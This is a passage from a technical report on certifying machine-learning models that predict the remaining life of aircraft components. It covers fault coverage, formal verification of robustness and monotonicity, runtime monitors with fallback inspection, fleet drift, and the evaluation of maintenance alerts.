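| New engines, all fault types (cross-validation) | 11.7 flights |
| The benchmark's own test engines | 11.5 flights |
| Each of nine fault sets withheld in turn, average | 12.2 flights |
| Isolated fan fault withheld | 19.6 flights |

The average error was only slightly higher for unfamiliar faults than for new engines, and the fan fault accounts for the whole increase. Without the fan, the average over the other eight sets would be about 11.3 flights. The fan errors were also in the dangerous direction. As the fan wore out, the model's damage index rose only part of the way, and the predicted life stayed near its maximum while the true remaining life fell.

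The researchers had an explanation from a separate study of the sensors. For each of the 286 ways to choose three of the 13 sensors, they fitted a small model to each of ten measures of component health and tested it on other engines. A model passed if its estimate followed the component's true health and reacted much less when only parts on the engine's other shaft were degrading. Six of the ten measures had at least one sensor combination that passed, but no combination passed for the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

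A possible cause is the engine's control system, which holds the fan speed steady by adjusting the fuel flow. A worn fan then shows up mainly in fuel flow and temperatures, which other faults also change. Henry and colleagues say they have not tested this interpretation. It is probably not the full explanation, because the low-pressure compressor failed the same search, but no other withheld set had an error above 13.3 flights.

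The sensor search used records of fan faults and still found no combination of sensors that could identify them. So a developer could fill the fan row of the coverage table with records from hundreds of engines and still have a model that does badly on fan faults, because cruise averages of three sensors don't contain enough information. Each cell should therefore have a test result as well as a count of records. Readings from take-off, when the engine works harder, might help identify these faults.

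The test was also milder than an unknown fault would be. Some of the other sets contain engines in which all five components degrade together, so the model's training data included worn fans in combination with other damage. The model also had rules for fan health from the start, which it would not have for a fault that nobody had thought of, and the researchers chose its sensors using data from the whole fleet.

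Henry and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the data. Every engine flies until it fails, so no histories are cut short, and damage never stops or gets repaired. They kept engine age out of the inputs because a model could score well on such a fleet from age alone, without detecting damage. They also capped the remaining life that the model had to predict, which lowers the reported error.

One leak remained because they corrected for flight conditions using the first fifth of each engine's life, and in service nobody knows when that fifth is over. They suggest using a fixed number of early flights instead, but have not yet measured how much this would change the results.

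### Coverage in place of traceability, and the fault nobody listed

Agogino and colleagues regard the data for a learned component as examples of its required behaviour, but note that engineers can't always trace requirements to data as they trace them to conventional code. To restore some of this traceability, they suggest checking that every requirement refers to at least one parameter of the operating domain and that every parameter appears in at least one requirement.

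They also describe a method that works on the records themselves. A program takes a formally written requirement and lists the ways in which each of its conditions can matter. The data set then needs at least one record for each way. If the requirement is to raise an alert when a pump's leakage or pressure swings exceed a limit, the data must include one pump that exceeds only the leakage limit and another that exceeds only the limit on pressure swings. This is similar to modified condition/decision coverage, with records in place of test runs.

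With these links, an assessor can start from a fault in the safety assessment and find its place in the domain, its records and the model's test results, or start from a record and find which part of the domain it supports. If a cell is empty, the developer has to collect more data, withdraw the claim for that cell or keep the fallback task there. Although the model's weights remain untraceable, the links are a fair substitute for one purpose of traceability, showing that nobody has overlooked a listed condition.

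A table of conditions and faults is much worse than structural coverage at revealing what is missing from the list. Structural coverage can expose code that corresponds to no requirement, but a fault that nobody listed has no row in the table and so leaves no empty cell. Agogino and colleagues call this kind of completeness "internal" because it assumes that someone has already identified all the relevant characteristics of the domain.

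For the EC 225 gearbox, for example, a coverage table based on the manufacturer's assumptions could have had many records in the row for fatigue that flakes the surface, but no row for the hidden crack that caused the accident.

Agogino and colleagues recommend exploring the domain systematically, as engineers do in a hazard analysis. For a pump, the developer could review its known failure modes, workshop findings and the history of similar pumps on other aircraft. Some faults will still be missing. A check for unusual inputs may catch a few of them in service, but others will produce ordinary readings until shortly before the failure. The airline can reduce this risk by regularly opening a sample of pumps that the model classifies as healthy, since a mechanic may notice damage that nobody had listed.

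## Robustness tests and formal proofs

Even if a data set has no empty cells, readings in service will almost never match its records exactly. Sensors are noisy, some break, and some aircraft fly in conditions at the limit of what the developer planned for. A model is robust if such differences do not cause unacceptable changes in its predictions.

Noise, broken sensors and the edge of the operating domain need separate tests because the prognostic function should respond differently to each. A little noise should barely change the estimate. If a sensor breaks, the function should reject its reading or issue a warning. At the edge of the domain, the estimate should still meet the accuracy requirements. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances and "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the domain, while many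 verification researchers use "robustness" for the response to small disturbances.

### Testing with noise, faults and extremes

To test how sensor noise affects the model, a developer adds random errors of the size given in the sensor's specification to a test record, runs the model again and repeats this thousands of times. This shows how much the estimate usually changes, but not the most it could change.

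Suppose a model has 400 inputs, and a 1 per cent error in any one of them shifts the estimate by half a flight. If the errors are independent and typically 1 per cent in size, most of them cancel, and the estimate typically shifts by 0.5 × √400 = 10 flights. If every error pushes the estimate the same way, it shifts by 200 flights. Random testing would practically never produce the second case, but this hardly matters for truly random noise, because the case would practically never occur in service either. A badly calibrated sensor, however, makes the same error in every reading, so its errors may not cancel. The developer should therefore also test constant offsets, and can use a search that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which the estimate changes fastest. Even if that search finds nothing, a bad combination of errors may still exist.

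Developers usually test for broken sensors with fault injection, in which they corrupt good records by freezing a reading, letting it drift, deleting it or swapping it with another. If a brake's thickness reading freezes, for example, the estimate stays the same while the carbon wears away, as in the earlier case of the failed data link.

No model can be accurate without the information it needs, so a fault injection test should check whether the whole function detects the fault. A small change in the estimate when a sensor fails can be a bad sign, because the model may not have been using that sensor. Fault injection also covers only the faults that someone thought of, and partial faults are easy to overlook. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses a partial fault in its case study, in which dirt or an insect covers part of a camera.

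Their study also presents a method for finding the limits of safe operation. A neural network steers a simulated aircraft along the centre line of a runway, starting each run from a different position and heading. A program learns which starts keep the aircraft within a set distance of the line, then chooses further runs close to the boundary between success and failure, much like the simulated testing by Durand and colleagues described earlier. At one intermediate distance, about half the runs succeeded, and those starting to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those starting to the right. With this result as a guide, He and colleagues suggest examining the training data, camera placement and controller design.

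A developer could do the same for a hydraulic pump by simulating long flights, hot climates and pumps close to 8,000 hours since overhaul. Ten such parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum, have 1,024 combinations of extremes. The simulator must also give the true remaining life at those extremes, where there are usually few real pumps to check it against. Some parts of the domain, such as the list of fault types, have no numerical limits.

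### Stating a property over a whole region

All these tests try a limited number of inputs. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that the model has a stated property for every input in a region.

Let f be the model, x a recorded input made up of readings x₁ to x_n, and x′ a changed version of it. *Local robustness* means that small changes to a chosen set P of readings cannot move the estimate by more than ε flights:

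|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ·|xᵢ| for i in P, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i.

With δ = 0.05, each reading in P may change by up to 5 per cent. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, also uses 5 per cent but gives the output separate lower and upper limits. Separate limits suit prognosis, because a developer could permit an estimate to become 30 flights shorter but only 5 flights longer. A percentage describes noise poorly for readings near zero, because it allows them almost no change. A fixed margin in the sensor's own units is better for those readings.

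*Monotonicity* means that signs of more damage never lengthen the predicted life. If D is a set of readings that rise with damage, such as vibration, and s is the largest shift considered, then

f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every x′ with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + s·|xᵢ| for i in D, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i.

For brake thickness, which falls with damage, the shift goes the other way.

A verification program, or verifier, either proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. A counterexample is an input for which the model violates the property, and the developer can run the model on it to see what happens. In one example from Cofer's slides, a verifier found that a collision-avoidance network did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

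A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false proof, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time, though that time can be impractically long. The tool PyRAT, for instance, is complete for networks built from the simple neurons used here, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

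### Interval bounds by hand

The two-neuron brake network from earlier is small enough to verify on paper. For a thickness of t per cent, it predicts

f(t) = 14 · max(0, t) + 20 · max(0, 10 − t).

The estimate is 140 flights at a thickness of t = 10. Suppose a 20 per cent error in the thickness must not change the estimate by more than 30 flights. The estimate then has to stay between 110 and 170 flights for every t from 8 to 12.

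The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron can contribute, then add them up. Neuron 1 contributes between 14 × 8 = 112 and 14 × 12 = 168 flights. For neuron 2, 10 − t lies between −2 and 2, so it contributes between 0 and 40. The total is between 112 and 208. That range contains every possible estimate, but it extends above 170, so it does not yet prove that the estimate never exceeds 170.

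There is no counterexample either. The figure of 208 combines neuron 1 at a thickness of 12 with neuron 2 at a thickness of 8, and no brake has both. The remedy is to split the region and try again:

| Thickness (%) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bounds on the estimate | Between 110 and 170? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 112 to 168 | 0 to 40 | 112 to 208 | Undecided |
| 10 to 12 | 140 to 168 | 0 | 140 to 168 | Yes |
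| 8 to 10 | 112 to 140 | 0 to 40 | 112 to 180 | Undecided |
| 8 to 9 | 112 to 126 | 20 to 40 | 132 to 166 | Yes |
| 9 to 10 | 126 to 140 | 0 to 20 | 126 to 160 | Yes |

The three pieces marked "yes" cover the whole region, which proves that the property holds for every thickness between 8 and 12, including values that no one would have tested.

A better method needs less splitting because it keeps t in the formula. Both neurons are active when t is between 8 and 10 per cent, so the estimate is 14t + 20(10 − t) = 200 − 6t, which lies between 140 and 152. The strongest current tools combine such bounds, which are linear in the inputs, with repeated splitting.

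Monotonicity does not hold, because below 10 per cent the estimate rises as the carbon gets thinner. Any two thicknesses in that range provide a counterexample.

Larger networks run into the time limit because the number of combinations to check can double with each neuron that could be on or off within the region. Twenty such neurons give up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but how many depends on the network and the region.

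### The bearing network of EASA and Collins

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on a real prognostic model in a joint project called ForMuLA, and published their report in April 2023. The model is a deep neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Colleagues at Collins supplied records of bearing degradation for training and testing. The researchers wrote requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. Existing tools could not efficiently check these properties across the whole domain, so the researchers checked each one in small regions around the points of the test set. They combined abstract interpretation,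 the family of methods that includes interval bounds, with a search for counterexamples by simulation.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for some of the agency's learning assurance objectives, covering stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It names scale as the main obstacle, and the tools needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. The project also used statistical methods to check the quality of the data.

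Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) cite ForMuLA as an example of using formal methods as a means of compliance, which aviation guidance now advocates. The results also went into MLEAP, the learning assurance research project discussed earlier, in which EASA made robustness one of three main topics.

### The Collins benchmark in 2026

Collins also turned the use case into a public benchmark for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

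The benchmark has three convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short stretches of sensor data. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs. There are 62 cases of three types:

- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent around a randomly chosen test point.
- **Monotonicity:** readings shift in one direction by 5 to 20 per cent from a test point.
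- **If-then:** whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range.

Seven of the 13 tools solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in the other 17. None of the seven took longer than 12.9 seconds on any case, and PyRAT never took longer than 1.4 seconds. The time limit averaged almost six minutes per case. For properties of this size, the problem of scale that EASA identified in 2023 is largely solved.

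The 17 counterexamples show that these networks violated 27 per cent of the properties their developer wrote for them. Some violations may be harmless, since a 40 per cent change in 16 readings is a very large disturbance, but a violation of monotonicity after a 5 per cent shift would be much harder to defend. An applicant would have to examine each violation, then retrain the model, narrow the operating domain or explain why the behaviour is acceptable.

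The robustness cases also change only 16 of the 400 inputs, or 4 per cent. A proof of this kind covers a brief glitch or a few corrupted values, but not ordinary noise, which affects every reading.

Other benchmarks give an idea of what happens beyond this size. These are the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner:

| Benchmark | What the verifier has to consider | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
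|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 400 to 800 inputs, mostly fixed in the robustness cases | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | From one pixel to all of them; 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Images, networks trained to be provably robust | Every pixel | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | Every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

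The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved all the cases for a network with 138 million parameters but left over a third of those for much smaller networks unsolved. The organisers of the second set had deliberately included cases that the tool had failed to solve in earlier trials, so its failure rate there is not typical. Still, a developer cannot assume that another prognostic model can be verified in the same time as the bearing network, particularly if more of the inputs vary.

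### Whether to trust the verifier

A faulty verifier can report a proof that does not exist. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although both tools had solved all 62 bearing cases. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

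A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the model on it. False proofs are harder to detect, so one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The organisers want every tool to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. This would help certification, because the authority could concentrate on a small checker. Until then, a developer could run two tools based on different methods, though both could still misinterpret a badly written property.

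Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the aircraft. Compressing the weights to 8 bits introduces much larger errors, and in the earlier example it shifted an estimate by almost ten flights. A developer who compresses the weights should verify the compressed network, since the proof for the original applies to different weights.

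### Models built for easier proof

A developer can choose a model that has a property by design instead of proving the property after training. In the two-neuron network, monotonicity fails because neuron 2 has a weight of −1 followed by a weight of 20. If training could use only weights of zero or more, every neuron's contribution would stay level or rise with thickness, and so would their sum. This proves monotonicity for every thickness without a verifier.

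The restriction also rules out some correct models. A single layer of such neurons can only produce a curve that gets steeper as thickness increases, so it cannot represent a predicted life that levels off for nearly new parts, which happens when developers cap the remaining life the model has to predict. Other monotone networks can represent such curves, but their designs are more complicated.

*Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Monotonic Neural Networks*, an example from the software company MathWorks, applies the idea to time by guaranteeing that the predicted life goes down as time passes. This is sensible for a part that only wears, but an overhaul lengthens a pump's life, so the airline would have to restart the model after each one. The guarantee is also weak on its own, because a formula that subtracts the number of flights made from 1,000 satisfies it without using any sensor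 data.

Training can also encourage monotonicity without guaranteeing it. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) trains a network to summarise a bearing's condition in one number, under three constraints. Removing constraints in turn showed that the monotonicity constraint gave the number a clearer trend and that another, linking it to vibration energy, made it more robust. These constraints apply only to the training records, so the developer still has to test or prove monotonicity for other inputs.

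Monotonic indicators can make the forecast less precise. *A Semi-Supervised Approach with Monotonic Constraints for Improved Remaining Useful Life Estimation* reports that estimates of a bearing's remaining life can vary widely when its health indicator stays flat for long stretches. A flat indicator looks the same with 500 hours left as with 300. The researchers partly made up for this by also giving the model the original features, which are not strictly monotonic. This improves the estimate, but a monotonic indicator then no longer guarantees a monotonic forecast.

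The loss of accuracy from training for robustness is clearest in image recognition. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained so that verifiers can prove their answers stable. One design, trained to withstand a change of 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 83.5 per cent of small, unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer both correct and stable for 66.0 per cent. When the design was trained to withstand 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The figures don't transfer to predictions of remaining life, where the inputs are fewer and the output is a number, but a developer should expect some loss of accuracy and measure it on late predictions in particular.

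Rules are easier to check than networks. If a model is a tree of "if" statements with 50 end points, a program can go through all 50 and find the highest estimate at each. Readable rules can still be wrong. The rule-based engine model of Henry and colleagues was readable but gave late predictions for worn fans.

### Stable and wrong

At 2 per cent thickness, a 5 per cent relative error in the reading changes the two-neuron network's estimate of 188 flights by only 0.6. The brake has about 28 flights left, so the estimate is about 160 flights too high. At 50 per cent thickness, the same relative error changes the estimate of 700 flights by 35. If the requirement allowed a change of at most 10 flights, the network would pass at 2 per cent thickness and fail at 50 per cent, even though only the second estimate is correct.

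Monotonicity catches this mistake, but it would not catch a network that added 160 flights to every estimate. If-then properties come closer to testing whether the model is right. A rule that a brake with less than 5 per cent left must get an estimate below 100 flights would expose both networks. But somebody has to know the right range in advance, which is easy only near the wear limit, as with the expected results of ordinary tests. So the developer still needs complete run-to-failure records to measure accuracy.

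The other weakness is that most proofs are local. Suppose a verifier proves robustness around 1,000 test points, letting each of the 400 inputs vary by 5 per cent of its range in either direction. Each region covers at most a tenth of the range in every dimension, so together they cover at most 1,000 × 0.1⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁹⁷, of the possible inputs. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because most combinations of readings never occur on a real bearing. But nobody knows what share of the combinations that do occur lies inside the proven regions. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how closely their local properties approximate the global ones.

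Statistics can fill part of this gap. If the developer proves that the property holds around test points from 299 independent bearings, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails for fewer than 1 per cent of bearings at a comparable point in their lives. Each check is a proof, but the conclusion about the fleet is an estimate that depends on the sample, as any other test result does.

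Proofs over the whole domain are possible when a network has few inputs, as with the five-input collision-avoidance networks in the table. When researchers first verified these networks, individual cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case. Properties that compare every pair of inputs are harder and require two copies of the network in one query. The competition introduced a file format for such queries in 2026, and in a new set of 50 monotonicity cases for collision-avoidance networks, four tools found a counterexample in every case.

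*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method for proving that a network's error stays below a threshold. The method divides the input space into regions and attempts the proof in each one. Where the proof fails, it generates more data and divides the region more finely. Clavière used it on a network for an avionics function, and it applies to networks that approximate a function of a few inputs whose limits are known.

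The brake model has only two inputs, the number of flights made and the thickness left. If the function rounds thickness to a hundredth of a per cent and no brake lasts more than 2,000 flights, there are about 20 million possible combinations. A computer can run the model on all of them and check, without a verifier, that it never predicts a longer life for a thinner brake. But it cannot check the model's error this way, because no formula gives the true remaining life for each combination.

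## Monitoring in use and falling back to inspection

Tests and proofs before entry into service cannot cover every reading the model will receive in use. The airline therefore has to catch individual predictions that it should not trust and, over the years, notice when the fleet has changed so much that the old evidence no longer applies.

### Checking a single prediction

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks inputs and predictions before a planner acts on them. For a brake, it could work in four steps:

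1. Check the sensors. The monitor rejects readings that are missing, out of date or impossible, and compares the rest with earlier ones. If the thickness stays at exactly 30 per cent for many landings, the sensor has probably frozen or the data link has failed.
2. Check the operating domain. The monitor looks up the brake's part number and the sensor's software version, then tests whether the combination of readings resembles the training records.
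3. Check the prediction against a limit calculated without the trained model. If these brakes lose 1 per cent of their thickness every 14 flights, a brake with 2 per cent left has about 28 flights, so the monitor should reject an estimate of 188.
4. If any check fails, withhold the estimate and order the fallback task, here an inspection of the wear pins.

Nobody measures the wear of a hydraulic pump so directly, but the limit can come from the lives of past pumps. Engineers often describe such lives with a Weibull distribution, which has a scale λ and a shape k. For a pump that has already run for t₀ hours, the probability of lasting another x hours is

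S(x | t₀) = exp[ (t₀/λ)^k − ((t₀ + x)/λ)^k ].

*Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Belaunzaran, Nappa and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate the remaining life of simulated engines that show no wear yet, because a neural network has no sign of damage to work from. A monitor could instead use the formula to set an upper limit on the model's estimates. With λ = 5,000 hours and k = 2, a pump that has run for 4,000 hours has a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 4,600, so the monitor could withhold any estimate above that. But it would accept an estimate of 2,000 hours for a pump that is about to fail, because the formula uses only the pump's age.

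### Measuring the distance from the training records

The domain check in step 2 is needed because range checks miss strange combinations, such as a brake with 95 per cent of its thickness left after 1,000 flights. A common test for these uses the Mahalanobis distance D:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is their average in the training records. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. If the training readings follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold for any chosen rate of false alarms. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) uses this test to remove outliers from wind turbine data. With two readings and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 9.21.

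Suppose the brake records average 700 flights made and 50 per cent thickness, with standard deviations of 400 flights and 30 percentage points, and a correlation of −0.9.

| Flights made | Thickness left | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.6 | Accepted |
| 1,000 | 95% | 25.5 | Rejected |
| 1,370 | 2% | 2.9 | Accepted |

The last brake is the kind for which the two-neuron network predicted 188 flights. Its readings are typical of a worn brake, so the test accepts them, and only the conventional limit in step 3 catches the late prediction.

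Real readings are seldom normally distributed, so a developer would do better to set the threshold from records kept out of training. According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the test also often fails on unfamiliar inputs that lie close to the training data. A refined version helps, but it works less well when there are many inputs, because their correlations are hard to estimate. The smallest bearing network in the verification benchmark has 400 inputs, so its covariance matrix would have 80,200 different entries, which the developer might have to estimate from a few dozen bearings.

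### Missed and false alarms on engines in service

Ameri, Montana and colleagues, in *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*, measured a related distance test on 138 Rolls-Royce engines over more than three years. One neural network predicts what a typical engine would read under the same flight conditions. A second network compresses the differences between predicted and actual readings into a short list of numbers, z. The alarm score is the squared distance between z and c, the average of the same engine's recent flights:

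s = ‖z − c‖².

With the threshold set to allow 2 per cent false alarms, the test detected 81.8 per cent of the faults, but faults were so rare that only 1.5 per cent of the alarms were correct. An airline that checked 500 engine records a day would get about ten false alarms a day. Requiring alarms on several flights in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the warning.

These rates are only a rough guide to an out-of-domain test for a prognostic model. The test that produced them looks for rapid changes in one engine and deliberately ignores slow wear, and the faults affected fuel and maintenance costs, not safety. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a change in operating conditions can look the same as a real fault. For a fault detector, an alarm about such a change is a false alarm,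 but an out-of-domain test should raise an alarm in both cases.

Airline data are also hard to classify. *Pneuma* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 25 models on faults in the system that supplies compressed air to the cabin, using data from 71,451 Airbus and Boeing flights. Even strong models struggled with subtle faults. The benchmark compares the last 100 flights before a fault with healthy flights, and leaves out flights 101 to 500 before the fault and the 50 after it. This gives cleaner labels, but an airline's monitor has to classify those ambiguous flights too, so its error rates would probably be higher.

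### Time to inspect, and when it runs out

In flight control, a monitor may have to act within seconds. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guides a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the network on morning images only and ran it in the afternoon. Monitors based on satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors had to slow or stop the aircraft before it left the runway.

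A rejected brake estimate is much less urgent. The airline usually has hours or days to send a mechanic, and the authority already accepts the inspection method. Lin and colleagues regard 100 flights, or 25 days at four flights a day, as enough notice to plan maintenance.

Falling back to inspection doesn't help if the monitor accepts a prediction that puts a failure later than it will happen. Checking the model's confidence catches some of these predictions. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) compared six methods on simulated engines and found that with all of them the error fell as confidence rose, so an airline could order an inspection whenever confidence is low. But some of the models were overconfident about one test engine, possibly because the training data contained an engine whose wear looked similar but was different.

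The fallback can also fail because the airline has stopped doing the inspections. Suppose mechanics used to inspect a pump every 500 hours, but the airline dropped the task after the last inspection, 3,000 hours ago. If the monitor now withholds an estimate, the inspection is already 2,500 hours overdue, so returning to the old schedule would not be enough.

A problem that affects the whole fleet is worse. If a sensor update puts all 100 pumps of a 50-aircraft fleet outside the domain on the same day, and the airline can inspect five pumps a night, the last aircraft waits 20 nights. At four flights a day, it makes about 80 flights without a valid estimate or an inspection. The safety assessment should rely on the fallback inspection only if the airline has the tools, trained mechanics and hangar time to do it before a damaged pump would fail. Updating a few aircraft at a time would also reduce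 the risk.

### Missing data under AC 43-218

The FAA's AC 43-218 covers lost data in more detail than wrong predictions. The design approval holder should decide how long an interruption is acceptable and how to account for the missing readings. An automated alert or a trained and authorised technician can identify a loss, and the airline has to explain how it will alert its staff if any part of the chain is missing.

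A failed on-board monitoring system comes under the minimum equipment list, which sets out which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The list does not cover ground equipment, so the airline handles a server failure through its procedures for missing data. If only the transmission fails, the aircraft may store the readings and send them later.

Gaps in the data can also distort decisions about the whole fleet. If an airline wants to lengthen an interval because few pumps have raised alerts, it should first check how many pumps were sending data. The FAA expects a procedure for this, based on how much missing information the design approval holder allows.

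### The runtime assurance pattern of ASTM F3269

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, gives a general design for combining an untrusted function with trusted safeguards. It was written for drones, but according to its scope it may also suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. The brake examples below are illustrations.

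| Part of the pattern | Job | Brake example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the useful work without full assurance | Trained model |
| Input manager | Checks data and passes on only what it has validated | Checks for frozen, missing and impossible readings |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour | Domain test and conventional wear limit |
| Switch | Selects which output the system uses | Withholds the estimate and opens a work order |
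| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Mechanic's inspection |

A person may serve as the recovery function, so the pattern can accommodate a mechanic.

The safeguards have to meet several conditions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that they need the same assurance level as the job done by the complex function. If a late prediction for a gear would be catastrophic and nothing else protects the aircraft, the monitor has to reach Level A. A monitor made of neural networks, like the engine test above, would then face the same assurance problems as the model it is supposed to check. (Independence can lower the level of the model, as in the gearbox example, but the trusted part still has to carry the burden.)

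The next condition is coverage, meaning that every point where the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation there. For a brake, a conventional wear limit covers late predictions, but a domain test does not cover them for a gear whose hidden crack produces normal readings, so the pattern does not justify relying on the model there.

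The 2017 edition of the standard adds up the delays in sensing, deciding and recovering so that the monitor's threshold leaves enough time for all three. If brake data take two days to arrive, a planner needs one day to decide and the replacement takes seven, the total is ten days, or 40 flights. At 14 flights per percentage point, the alarm has to come with at least 2.9 per cent of the thickness left, plus a margin for uneven wear.

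Cofer also asks whether designers can make the monitor and the backup simpler to verify than the learned component. They can for a brake, because the thickness is a direct measure of wear. This is doubtful for a gear, because a simple calculation that reliably recognised late predictions would have to estimate roughly how much life the gear had left, and an engineer with such a calculation would hardly need the trained model.

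A monitor can fail silently. The airline can check for this by regularly sending stored records with known faults through the whole chain and confirming that each one leads to a work order.

### Drift in the fleet

A fixed model can become less accurate as the fleet changes, which engineers call drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as longer flights. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, such as when a new seal material makes the same leakage rate less serious.

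Ameri and colleagues report that the composition of an engine fleet changed by about 7 per cent a year over six years, because of modifications, production changes and ageing. The mix of routes changed by about 6 per cent a year. They estimate that a model trained in 2018 would match only 45 per cent of the fleet by 2024. Losing 7 per cent a year would leave about 65 per cent after six years, so the figures are best treated as approximate. On either figure, much of the fleet would be unlike the training data.

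A developer can test in advance how a model handles some of these changes. *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (2024) does this for a change of routes by training models on data from engines that make short flights and testing them on data from engines that make medium and long ones.

In service, the Rolls-Royce system monitors the differences between actual readings and those its engine model predicts for the same conditions, because simply comparing old and new readings would raise an alarm every summer. It ignores shifts below thresholds such as 0.2 standard deviations and retrains only if a shift persists for several weeks or affects several variables. Retraining reduced the error in predicted turbine gas temperature, which had risen steadily.

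This is good evidence that retraining restored the model's ability to predict normal readings, but not that it preserved the ability to find faults. The researchers had no reliable fault labels for the whole period, because verified maintenance records often arrive long after the sensor data. They acknowledge that low error on healthy engines does not guarantee detection of new kinds of fault.

### Boeing's alerts for a 737 valve

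*Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes how Boeing's engineers manage a catalogue of thousands of maintenance alerts, from each alert's development to its retirement. During a "burn-in" period after release, the engineers compare the number of alerts per flight with the number they expected. They measure effectiveness later, once airlines are used to the alert. For alerts based on machine learning, the paper recommends setting limits on drift early and monitoring them. Any change to the component or the monitoring system should trigger a review.

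One example is a valve on the 737 MAX that controls the air used to cool hot air taken from the engines. Its usual fault was a torn seal. Boeing's first alert used full flight recordings, which took one to two days to arrive and process. A second version ran on the aircraft and gave the same warning without the delay.

The supplier then modified the valve to prevent the tear, so modified valves no longer need the alerts. Replacing the old valves has taken years and continues. Boeing is suppressing the alerts for airlines that report having made the change. This depends on accurate reports, because an airline with a few old valves still in its stores could lose its warning for them. AC 43-218 addresses the same risk by recommending that airlines track or separate interchangeable parts in mixed fleets.

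The old alert does not transfer to the new valve, whose failure modes are less clear. Engineers expect to need motor current readings, which the aircraft does not yet make available for alerts.

Sindewald and colleagues find it difficult to use removal records and logbooks to judge alerts. They suggest first checking how often airlines accept and complete the recommended work, then examining the worst alerts in detail. This is practical for a large catalogue of advisory alerts, but it would be a poor measure for airworthiness credit. A model that never issues alerts for one kind of damage could still have a high acceptance rate, because airlines can only accept or reject alerts they receive.

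### What workshop findings can confirm

To find missed damage, the airline has to compare predictions with what happens to the parts. But it never learns how long the parts it removes early would have lasted, which biases the comparison.

Suppose 30 pumps wear out in a year. The model warns in time about 27, which the airline removes, and misses three, which fail in service.

- If the airline looks only at the pumps it removed after a warning, all 27 are worn and the model seems perfect.
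- If it looks only at pumps whose full life is known, there are three, and the model was late for every one.
- If it combines the two groups, it gets the correct miss rate of 10 per cent.

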